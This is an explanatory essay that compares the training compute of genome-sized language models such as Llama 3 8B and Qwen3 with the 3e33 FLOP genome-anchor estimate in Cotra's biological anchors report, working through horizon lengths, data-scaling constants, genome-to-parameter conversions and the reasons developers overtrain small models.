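# Training compute of genome-sized language models compared with the genome anchor's estimate

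## Parameters, training compute and the forecast based on the human genome

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much training compute a developer would need for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One version of the estimate assumes a neural network with about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes. The result is about 3e33 FLOP, a 3 followed by 33 zeros. Companies have since trained language models with about ten times that many parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using about 1e24 FLOP each, roughly one three-billionth of the estimate.

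Cotra's 3e33 is a guess at the training compute needed to reach a certain goal, while 1e24 is the compute companies used to train small models that nobody expected to reach it. The factor between them is therefore not the size of Cotra's mistake. How far it counts against the guess depends on how close such models come to the goal, whether more training would bring them closer, and whether the guess was about networks of this kind at all.

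These models are "genome-sized" only in their number of parameters, to within a factor of about ten. They were trained on text, and DNA plays no part in how they work.

### What training costs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. The network converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by its parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce a prediction. At the start the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. Training consists of running the network on real text, comparing each prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, describes this as trial and error on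 a massive scale. People don't have to write out instructions for a task, but training requires a great many examples and the processing power to go through them.

The price is easy to work out. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with scale, counts training compute in this way, and the sum gives a rule of thumb:

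training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule of thumb leaves out a term in the paper's full formula that grows with the length of the passages the network processes. By this rule, a network with a billion parameters needs about 6 billion FLOP for every token of training text, or 6e21 FLOP for a trillion tokens. Doubling either the parameters or the text doubles the compute, so two networks with the same number of parameters can differ a thousandfold in training compute if one processes a thousand times as much text.

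*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to published models and gets 7.2e23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1.7e24 for Qwen3 8B. The round figure of 1e24 comes from these two estimates. It is about nine and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below 3e33.

### What the report set out to forecast

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. She told Filan in an interview for the podcast AXRP that the organisation most needed to know whether transformative AI within ten or twenty years was a real possibility, since the answer would change how much it spent and on what. Her report is more than 200 pages long and is dated July 2020. The public version remained a draft, and Cotra called its quantitative estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report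 on AI timelines*, the post that released it.

Forecasters in the 1990s, including Ray Kurzweil, used a simpler method. They estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when a machine that powerful would be cheap, which gave dates between about 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the large amount of computation needed to find a program that makes such a machine behave like a brain. In machine learning, training is the search for that program, and most of the report tries to estimate how much computation it would take.

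The forecast is for what Cotra calls a transformative model, a single trained model whose copies, once running everywhere, would have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. In the interview with Filan, she said the world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. She thought a virtual worker able to do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough, and that something a little less capable overall might be too. The single model is a simplification. Several specialised systems might together have the same effect sooner, and a shortage of suitable data or training environments might delay it even after the compute became affordable.

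Cotra's forecast has two parts, according to a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in computing and AI. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and better algorithms. The figure of 3e33 FLOP belongs to the first part, so it assumes 2020 methods. Llama 3 and Qwen3 benefited from several more years of improvements, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

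The two halves of the forecast have not held up equally well. The report's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which Cotra moved forward to 2040 in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that compute-based models like this one now give central estimates for artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to one input to the affordability half. The report assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but later measurements put the figure at about 200 per cent. If that diagnosis is right, the late date is weak evidence against the 3e33 estimate, which has to be judged on other evidence.

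### Subjective seconds and horizons

Cotra's figure of 3e33 FLOP rests on two units. One is the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Someone reading an easy novel gets through three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, even if that is only a millisecond. By this measure, the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, amount to about 100 billion subjective seconds, which Cotra equates with roughly a hundred human lifetimes of reading.

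The other unit, effective horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A student who works on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer gets one piece of feedback for 3,600 seconds of work. A language model in ordinary training gets feedback on every token. If both needed a million pieces of feedback to learn their task, the student's kind of learning would take thousands of times as much experience and, on a computer, thousands of times as much compute.

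Cotra assumed that the amount of training data needed grows in direct proportion to the horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), which reports experiments on programs that learn from rewards, found that the amount needed was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. For long horizons the fixed part is relatively small, so Cotra's assumption is a good approximation. However, the test environments were artificial, and nobody has run the experiment with horizons of years.

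The word "effective" covers a complication. Most tasks mix skills with quick feedback and skills with slow feedback, and Cotra gives a toy case to show how they might average out. A simulated creature has a body that is very hard to control, and it earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is complicated, but the feedback is immediate. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per attempt, yet there is almost nothing to learn. If N stands for how much there is to learn about moving and M for how much there is to learn about direction, the effective horizon is something like

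(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With N ten thousand times as large as M, this comes to about 2 steps. A task that takes a very long time to finish can therefore have a short effective horizon if little of the learning depends on long-term feedback. The largest uncertainty in the report was how much a transformative model's learning would depend on such feedback, and Cotra considered effective horizons from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. A later post, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, questions whether anyone can estimate the effective horizon precisely enough to use it in a forecast. Developers can do most of the training on tasks with quick feedback and add a little training on slow tasks at the end. A calculation that uses the full length of the final task will then give an estimate that is much too high.

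### Six hypotheses

No single biological quantity is the obvious counterpart of training compute, so Cotra's report uses several. She set up six hypotheses, worked out a probability distribution for each, and weighted the hypotheses by how likely she thought each was to be roughly right about the compute required.

| Hypothesis | Biological starting point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
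| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computation per second; typical horizon about 32 subjective seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Bytes in the human genome, with the brain's computation per second | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's computation per second; typical horizon about 9 subjective hours | 3e34 | 30% |
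| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's computation per second; typical horizon about one subjective year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, with the genome anchor's near the middle. The genome anchor has a tenth of the total weight, so most of the forecast does not depend on it.

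Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from an estimate that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds, that adds up to 1e24 FLOP, which happens to be the same round figure as for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. She then raised the median by about three orders of magnitude, partly because artificial networks need far more examples than people do. She raised it again, to 1e28, reasoning that if a few million dollars' worth of compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

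### The intuition behind the genome anchor

A human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is too small to list every connection, since there are well over 100,000 synapses for each byte. It is closer to a compact recipe for growing a brain that then learns. Evolution varied the recipe and kept the versions that worked, so it searched a space vastly smaller than the space of possible brains. The genome anchor is based on the idea that researchers might be able to take the same shortcut by training a model that has few parameters but does as much computing as a brain.

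In conversation with Filan, Cotra placed the genome anchor halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes researchers can more or less write down the learning procedure a baby is born with, while the evolution anchor assumes they must repeat evolution's whole search for it. The genome anchor assumes they still have to search, but only over something as small as a genome, and with modern training methods, which are far more efficient than natural selection. The compute estimate remains high because a genome can be judged only by whether its owner survives and reproduces, which takes years. The estimate therefore uses a horizon of several subjective years per data point.

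Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build the model the genome anchor describes. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, whereas this model would have to perform millions. Nobody knew how to do this, and if it were easy, researchers would already have done it to save money. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary network in this respect, has about ten times as many parameters as the genome anchor's model but does far less computing with each.

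She found another interpretation more plausible. The size of the genome might indicate how much a model has to learn from slow feedback, like the M in the toy case, while everything else comes from training that has quick feedback and takes little compute. The network could then have a normal design and be much larger than a genome. On this interpretation, an 8-billion-parameter model is not the right size for a direct test.

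Cotra's main evidence against either version came from mice. All placental mammals have genomes of about the same size, so the same reasoning should apply to a mouse-sized brain, which needs far less computation per second. If such a model runs on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and needs one hour-long example for each of its 7.5e8 parameters, training it would take 2.7e23 FLOP, or about $2.25 million at 2020 prices. At that price, a developer should have been able to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in a few minutes of play. Several groups had tried, but no such model existed in 2020. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. She still gave it a weight of 10 per cent, mostly because of the idea that the genome limits how much slow feedback an ordinary network needs.

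## How the genome anchor reaches about 3e33 FLOP

Cotra reached the genome anchor's estimate by multiplication. She took the amount of computing a transformative model would do in one subjective second, the length of experience it would need for one useful piece of feedback, and the number of such pieces it would need altogether. The three neural-network hypotheses use the same formula with different inputs:

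training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value for the genome anchor |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 1e16 |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | about 1.7e8 (five to six years) |
| P | Number of parameters | 7.5e8 |
| K, α | Constants that set how much data a network of a given size needs | 1,700 and 0.8 |

The last part of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of data points. Each data point is one stretch of experience of length H, with feedback at the end.

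Like Cotra's formula, the rule of thumb for language models multiplies the compute per example by the number of examples. It also triples the compute needed to run the network, to account for adjusting the parameters. Cotra's formula has no separate term for that, but a factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in her inputs.

### Computing per subjective second

Cotra's central figure for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP per second. She multiplied it by ten to get F because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used ten to a thousand times as much energy to run and cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to make. Cotra thought a brain's computation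 per second was more like the energy needed to run a technology than the cost of making it, so her factor of ten is at the low end of the ten-to-a-thousand range.

Counting FLOP per subjective second keeps hardware speed from affecting the estimate. In an example Epoch AI quotes, a model performs a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain but also reads a thousand times as fast, so its F is the same as the brain's.

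### Parameters

Each base pair in DNA can take one of four values, so four base pairs fit into one byte, and the roughly 3 billion in the human genome fit into 750 million bytes. Cotra set P to this number without adjusting it, and allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude either way. Her range runs from 750,000 to 750 billion parameters, which includes the 8-billion-parameter models.

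Cotra noted that a more careful estimate would account for how closely a human design could match the genome's compactness and how much of the genome relates to the brain. A less compact design would raise P, while excluding DNA for other organs, such as the liver and skin, would lower it. She made a tenfold allowance for inefficient engineering in F but none in P. A tenfold increase in P would multiply the number of data points, and therefore the total compute, by about six.

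### The horizon

Cotra gave each doubling of H between one and 32 subjective years the same probability. The median is about five and a half years, or 1.7e8 seconds. The figure comes from an argument about how people learn.

Professional players of the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 train for a few years. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's Dota program trained on 7,000. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new jobs or new areas of science about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that anyone could write a training method that efficient by hand. Her best guess was that developers would use existing slow methods to find a model with a faster learning process of its own, an approach called meta-learning.

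To compare how well two models learn, a developer has to let both of them learn something first. In evolution, that comparison took a whole generation, which lasted months or years for most of the relevant period. Cotra used the length of a generation as her starting point for H. In one form of training she described, many copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. The model would have to run far faster than a person for the training to finish.

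She also listed reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward a model for steps that they know will help later, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Some skills, such as the rules of arithmetic, carry over from short problems to long ones. For these reasons, she considered short and medium horizons for the neural-network hypotheses, but she gave the genome anchor only a long one because evolution tests a genome slowly.

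### The number of data points

Multiplying F by H gives the cost of a single data point:

1e16 × 1.73e8 = 1.73e24 FLOP

That is about as much as the entire training of Qwen3 8B. Dividing the median estimate by this cost gives the number of data points it implies:

3e33 ÷ 1.73e24 ≈ 1.7e9

This is between two and three data points per parameter, each several years long. Together they contain almost 10 billion years of experience, about three million times as much as GPT-3's training text.

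The constants K and α should reproduce the stated median, but they give a figure twelve times higher. They come from a worked example in which Cotra estimates what it would take to train a model to master unfamiliar video games. The number of data points there is 1,700 × P^0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74 per cent. The printed calculation mistakenly uses 1e11 for P, but the printed answer is correct only for the 3e9 parameters she had just assumed. With the genome anchor's 7.5e8 parameters, the formula gives about 2.1e10 data points, or 29 per parameter, and training would take about 3.7e34 FLOP.

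Cotra does not explain the difference where she sets out the anchors. It also appears in the three neural-network hypotheses, where the same constants give values about 2 to 20 times her medians. The difference may come from how she calculated the medians. *Draft report on AI timelines* mentions a quantitative model written in Python that combines whole probability distributions, and the resulting median can differ from the product of the central values.

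Epoch AI's summary also gives a different median, about 1e33 FLOP rather than the 3e33 in Cotra's chapter on the anchors. Its medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon networks are different too, and its weights differ slightly, so it probably follows another version of the draft. These differences matter little to a comparison with 1e24 FLOP, because the lowest of these figures is still nine orders of magnitude higher, and the constants from the video-game example would widen the gap.

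The uncertainty about P, the number of parameters, matters more. The number of data points scales as P^0.8, so changing P by three orders of magnitude changes the number of data points by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Varying P by that much in either direction, with everything else at its central value, gives estimates from about 1e31 to nearly 1e36 FLOP.

### How far the data constants can be trusted

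Cotra's constants describe how data requirements grew with size in networks already trained. The genome anchor requires less extrapolation from this trend than the neural-network hypotheses do, because 7.5e8 parameters is close to the size of networks that existed in 2020, while the neural-network hypotheses extend the trend to about 3e14 parameters.

Errors in α have little effect on the genome anchor. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* cites later results suggesting that data and parameters may grow in direct proportion, which would make α equal to 1. In the discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a defender of the post's argument puts the probability of that value at more than half. If α is 1 and the trend still passes through the known networks with about a billion parameters, the data requirement for a network of 3e14 parameters rises about twelvefold,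 while the requirement for a genome-sized one hardly changes.

K is a bigger worry because it may depend heavily on the task. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* compared how long a network should train before a larger network becomes the better use of compute. A network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a simple task of recognising handwritten digits with immediate feedback. The paper cites a difference of only about 20 times between models that predict text and models that predict images. Some of the factor of 2,000 may come from Dota's longer horizon, which H already covers in Cotra's formula. The rest would be a difference in K, and nobody has measured K for a task on which a model learns to learn over several years.

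### A compact architecture

Cotra considered two interpretations of the genome anchor, which lead to about the same total but describe very different models. Under the literal interpretation, researchers starting in 2020 could design a transformative model with only about 7.5e8 parameters after two to five years of trying.

Such a model would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra expected an ordinary network with the same F to have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and to perform about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. The compact model would therefore do the same amount of computing with 1/400,000 as many parameters.

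A program can do a lot of computation with few learned parameters. Cotra's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which learned from thousands of master games how much weight to give factors such as king safety. Its engineers had already written the rest of the program, including the list of factors. The designers of an ordinary neural network need to understand much less, because training determines so much of how the network works. Cotra saw any large cut in the number of parameters as a move away from machine learning and towards conventional programming, where people have to know how what they are building works.

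For the compact model, that might mean working out how the genome directs a brain's growth and copying the process, or inventing something equally effective without that knowledge. Cotra doubted that researchers could do either quickly.

A suitable design might still be impossible to train. The standard method calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result. Cotra pointed out that there was very little evidence about whether this would work when each parameter affects millions of operations. Training might have to take much longer, or developers might have to do without these calculations. In either case, the data requirement would probably grow faster with size than for ordinary networks, and the constants behind the 3e33 estimate would no longer apply.

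Some experimental evidence also suggests that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of size for a model like this. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* reports training runs on simple video games, with networks that varied in either width or depth. The researchers counted parameters differently in the two sets of runs, and the best size for a given compute budget seemed much smaller for the deep networks. When they measured size by the FLOP a network performs at each step, the two sets of results were much closer. They suggested using that measure to compare networks that do very different amounts of computing per parameter.

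If the suggestion holds in such an extreme case, the compact model would need as much data as an ordinary network doing the same amount of computing. Cotra's exponent implies about 30,000 times as many data points, which would raise the estimate from 3e33 to about 1e38 FLOP, her median for the long-horizon network. The experiments involved nothing close to millions of FLOP per parameter, so this is a long extrapolation. Still, the estimate for a compact model depends on the untested assumption that the model would need data in proportion to its few parameters, however much computing it does with them.

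A person's genome is fixed before birth, and most of what an adult knows comes from later experience, which changes the synapses. A model whose parameters correspond to a genome would therefore have to acquire most of its knowledge while running and store it outside those parameters, whereas an ordinary language model's parameters hold nearly everything it has learned.

### A limit on slow lessons

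On the interpretation Cotra preferred, the genome limits only how many of a large, ordinary network's data points have to be years long. How much this matters depends on how training combines short and long data points, and Cotra had heard three views on this from researchers. One was that predicting what comes next would account for nearly all of the training. The model would learn useful concepts from it and need only a little extra training to apply them, so the effective horizon would be short. Another was that a substantial share of the data, perhaps 1 or 10 per cent, would have to consist of long episodes, which would then use nearly all of the compute.

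The remaining view was that each longer horizon needs fewer examples, because skills partly carry over. Suppose the horizons run from one second to about 32 years in tenfold steps, and each in turn receives a fixed share of the data not yet assigned. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, or 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. Cotra was at first most sympathetic to the view that long episodes would dominate, but ended up very unsure.

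She described the genome anchor as a version of that view with a specific number of long episodes. With the constants from the video-game example, the formula gives about 6.5e14 data points for an ordinary network of 3e14 parameters. If 1.7e9 of those data points last for years, they make up fewer than three in a million. They take 3e33 FLOP, more than 99 per cent of the compute, while all the others, at one subjective second each, take less than 1e31. The average horizon over the whole of training is about eight minutes.

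Both interpretations therefore give a total of about 3e33 FLOP, although the large network has some 400,000 times as many parameters as the compact one. Even for the large network, Cotra saw no strong reason to prefer the genome over other ways of guessing how much a model has to learn from slow feedback.

### Expected savings from better algorithms

Cotra used "2020 methods" to mean the existing ones and whatever researchers could develop from them in two to five years. She expected the requirement to fall as methods improved further, and for the genome anchor she assumed it would halve every three years until it had fallen by a factor of about a thousand. That takes the median from 3e33 in 2020 to a floor of about 3e30 by 2100. At a steady pace, it would fall to about 8e32 by 2026, after two halvings, and reach the floor around 2050.

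*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes these rates from her report. The main evidence for them was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image-recognition programs. They retrained six leading designs dating from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best-known design of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

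Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody had one to measure improvements on, whereas researchers can test a new image program directly against the old ones. Progress might also have to come in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement, before the total compute requirement fell by half. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other, and algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed. Even her full thousandfold saving would leave the requirement about three million times higher than the 1e24 FLOP used to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

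## Which language models are genome-sized, and what they took to train

Cotra's genome anchor starts from a number of bytes, but developers describe language models by their number of parameters. Depending on the conversion method, a network the size of the human genome has from about 400 million to about 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B are at the top of that range, and several smaller models fall inside it.

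### From base pairs to bytes

Gelbart's *Compressing genomes* (2013) allows 2 bits for each of 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, and gets 750 megabytes, the same as Cotra. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists a more exact length of 3.08 billion base pairs in its entry *Overall genome size*, which gives 770 megabytes.

Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, which together come to about 1.5 gigabytes. But the second copy adds very little information because it is almost the same as the first. Gelbart assumes that a person's genome differs from a standard one at about 0.1 per cent of positions, or 3 million places. Listing those differences, with 32 bits for each position and 2 for the letter found there, takes only about 13 megabytes.

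A bigger uncertainty is how much of the DNA is functional. About half of the human genome consists of repetitive sequences, and natural selection seems to protect only about a tenth of the genome from mutation. Biologists disagree about the rest, and their estimates of the functional share range from about 10 to 80 per cent. The genome anchor is meant to measure what evolution had to find, so there is a case for counting only the protected tenth, which is 75 megabytes. Cotra counted all 750 megabytes for simplicity. She thought the figure was fairly certain and that "information in the genome" was a much clearer idea than the brain's FLOP per second.

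### From bytes to parameters

Cotra counted one parameter per byte of the genome, which gives 7.5e8 parameters. By that count, an 8-billion-parameter model is about 11 times the size of a genome. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, is slightly smaller than a genome.

Comparing file sizes gives a different answer. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, the size of about 21 genomes. A 750-megabyte file, the size of one genome, has room for 375 million parameters. But the developer chooses how many bits to use, so the file size can change while the number of parameters stays the same. At 32 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, or about 43 genomes. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, which describes how the company built three small models, mentions versions with most of the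 numbers cut from 16 bits to 8, which roughly halves the size of the files.

A third method is to measure how much information the parameters can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style networks on sequences of random tokens. No part of a random sequence helps to predict the rest, so a network can beat chance only on sequences it has stored. The researchers knew exactly how many bits of information each dataset contained, and they calculated how many bits it would still take to write the dataset down using the network's predictions. The difference is the amount the network had memorised. With larger datasets, this amount rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the network's capacity.

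The networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Those with 32-bit parameters held 3.83 bits on average, and those with 16-bit parameters held 3.51. Doubling the file size by using 32 bits instead of 16 added only about 9 per cent to what a network could store, which is a good reason not to judge a model's size by its file size. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model needs about 1.7 billion parameters to hold the genome's 6 billion bits, and an 8-billion-parameter model can hold nearly five genomes.

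That last step is a long extrapolation, because the networks behind these averages had 80,000 to 7 million parameters, and Llama 3 8B is more than a thousand times larger than the largest of them. Other experiments have produced lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up facts and found about 2 bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels, but its networks were tiny, and the smallest could store only about 5,000 bits.

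| Conversion | Parameters equal to one genome | Genomes in 8 billion parameters | Genomes in 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size at 16 bits per parameter | 3.8e8 | 21 | 1.6 |
| One parameter per byte (Cotra) | 7.5e8 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.7e9 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Capacity of 2 bits per parameter | 3e9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Capacity of 0.8 bits per parameter | 7.5e9 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

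Capacity is probably the fairest basis for comparison, because it treats DNA and networks alike. A genome of this length could record at most six billion bits, and the measured capacity is the most that a network's parameters recorded in experiments. But the experimental measurements differ by more than a factor of four, and Cotra's simple rule gives a result within the range of the other methods. The choice of method also makes little difference to her compute estimate, since moving from 7.5e8 parameters to 7.5e9 would raise it only about sixfold.

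On these figures, a language model with between about 400 million and 8 billion parameters can reasonably be called genome-sized. Qwen3 0.6B is the closest to Cotra's central figure, models with 2 or 3 billion parameters are the best match by measured capacity, and the 8-billion-parameter models only just qualify. Llama 3 70B is too large, at more than 90 times Cotra's figure. If only the protected tenth of the genome counts, the range is about 40 million to 750 million parameters. Qwen3 0.6B still fits, but models with 2 billion parameters or more are too large.

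### The compute for each model

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Running the network takes 2 of these, and the backward pass, which works back through the layers, takes the other 4. The backward pass takes twice as much compute because it calculates two results for each parameter, each with one multiplication and one addition. For each layer, it starts with how much the error would change if the layer's output changed slightly. Multiplying this by the input that the parameter multiplied shows how to change the parameter. Multiplying it by the parameter shows how the error depends on the input, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Training updates the parameters only once per batch, which often contains millions of tokens, so the update adds almost no compute per token.

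The rule has two errors that partly cancel. In Llama 3 8B, about half a billion parameters form a table with an entry for each possible token. The network looks up entries in this table without any multiplication, so counting these parameters overstates the compute by 6 or 7 per cent. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the passage, which adds about 13 per cent for passages of 8,192 tokens. The net error is therefore less than 10 per cent.

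Meta's largest Llama 3 model provides a check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on the family, gives its size as 405 billion parameters, its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens and its training compute as 3.8e25 FLOP. The rule gives the same compute:

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP

For the small models, the token counts come from the developers. Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B, the page that accompanies the download, lists "15T+" tokens. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion for every model in the family, whatever its size. About 30 trillion of those tokens were general text in 119 languages and dialects. Another 5 trillion leaned towards science, mathematics, code and reasoning, and the last few hundred billion came from long documents. The results are:

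Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8e9 × 1.5e13 = 7.2e23 FLOP

Qwen3 8B: 6 × 8e9 × 3.6e13 = 1.7e24 FLOP

Qwen3 0.6B: 6 × 6e8 × 3.6e13 = 1.3e23 FLOP

Later small models have used similar amounts of compute. IBM trained its three Granite 4.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens each and released the 8-billion-parameter version in April 2026, according to its model card, *Granite-4.1-8B* (2026). That version took as much compute to train as Llama 3 8B had two years earlier. Liquid AI's model card, *LFM2.5 2.6B Base* (2026), lists 2.69 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, and *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of the same size trained on 23 trillion.

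Trinity Nano is a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion parameters, of which only about 1 billion are active for any one token (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). All 6 billion count towards its size, but only the active parameters count towards its compute.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8e9 | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2e23 |
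| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8e9 | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7e24 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 6e8 | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3e23 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3e9 | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0e23 |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 2025 | 3e9 | 23 trillion | 7,700 | 4.1e23 |
| Trinity Nano | 2026 | 6e9 (1e9 active) | 10 trillion | 1,700 (10,000 per active parameter) | 6e22 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 2026 | 8e9 | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2e23 |
| LFM2.5 2.6B | 2026 | 2.7e9 | 34 trillion | 12,600 | 5.5e23 |

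The model in the table that used the most training compute took about 30 times as much as the one that used the least. The round figure of 1e24 FLOP is about right for the models with 8 billion parameters, but it is nearly eight times too high for Qwen3 0.6B, the model closest to Cotra's parameter count.

### Why developers overtrain small models

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large network on a little text or a small network on a lot. The network's predictions suffer if it has too little text to make use of its size, or if it is too small to make full use of the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the split that gave the best predictions and found it at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model the team trained to demonstrate it.

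Every model in the table is far beyond that point. With the compute used for Llama 3 8B, Meta could have trained a network of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The compute used for Qwen3 0.6B could have trained a network of about 33 billion parameters, 55 times larger. According to the 2022 result, either larger network would have predicted text better than the small one trained with the same compute.

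The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. Meta's Llama 3 announcement (2024) puts the optimum for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. Based on later experiments, Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 39 tokens per parameter, which it considered close to optimal for such a large compute budget. Compared with any of these ratios, 1,900 tokens per parameter is extreme overtraining, and 60,000 is even more extreme.

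Developers do this because training is only part of the compute a model uses. Running a network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes or generates, so a 77-billion-parameter model takes almost ten times as much compute to run as Llama 3 8B. Meta gives this reason in its announcement, saying that a larger model can reach the same performance with less training compute, but that people generally prefer the smaller one because it is much more efficient to use.

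Suppose, for example, that a network of 16 billion parameters could match Llama 3 8B with half the training compute. Choosing it would save 3.6e23 FLOP in training but use an extra 1.6e10 FLOP for every token when run, so the saving would be gone after about 22 trillion tokens. A million people using 60,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in a year. When a company lets anyone download a model, as Meta does, users pay to run it themselves and have even more reason to want a small one.

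A 77-billion-parameter model also needs about 155 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, far more than a phone or an ordinary computer has. Liquid AI designed its model to run on people's own devices, so a larger network trained on less text would have been no use, however well it performed.

Overtraining a small model also adds little compute for a company that is training large ones anyway. The Qwen team had already collected 36 trillion tokens for its largest model, and the full training of Qwen3 0.6B took less than 3 per cent of that model's compute. Meta found that its first two Llama 3 models were both still improving after 15 trillion tokens, though each further gain took a larger multiple of text. Without overtraining, these models would have used less compute, and the gap between them and Cotra's 3e33 would be wider.

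### A check against Meta's GPU-hours

The rule of thumb counts the arithmetic that training requires, but compute can also be estimated from the hardware. According to Meta's model card, training Llama 3 8B took 1.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), equal to 4.7e9 seconds of work by a single chip. In its announcement, Meta reports that its most efficient set-up for the largest Llama 3 models achieved more than 400 trillion FLOP per second on each chip. Multiplying that speed by the chip time gives about 1.9e24 FLOP, 2.6 times the 7.2e23 from the rule.

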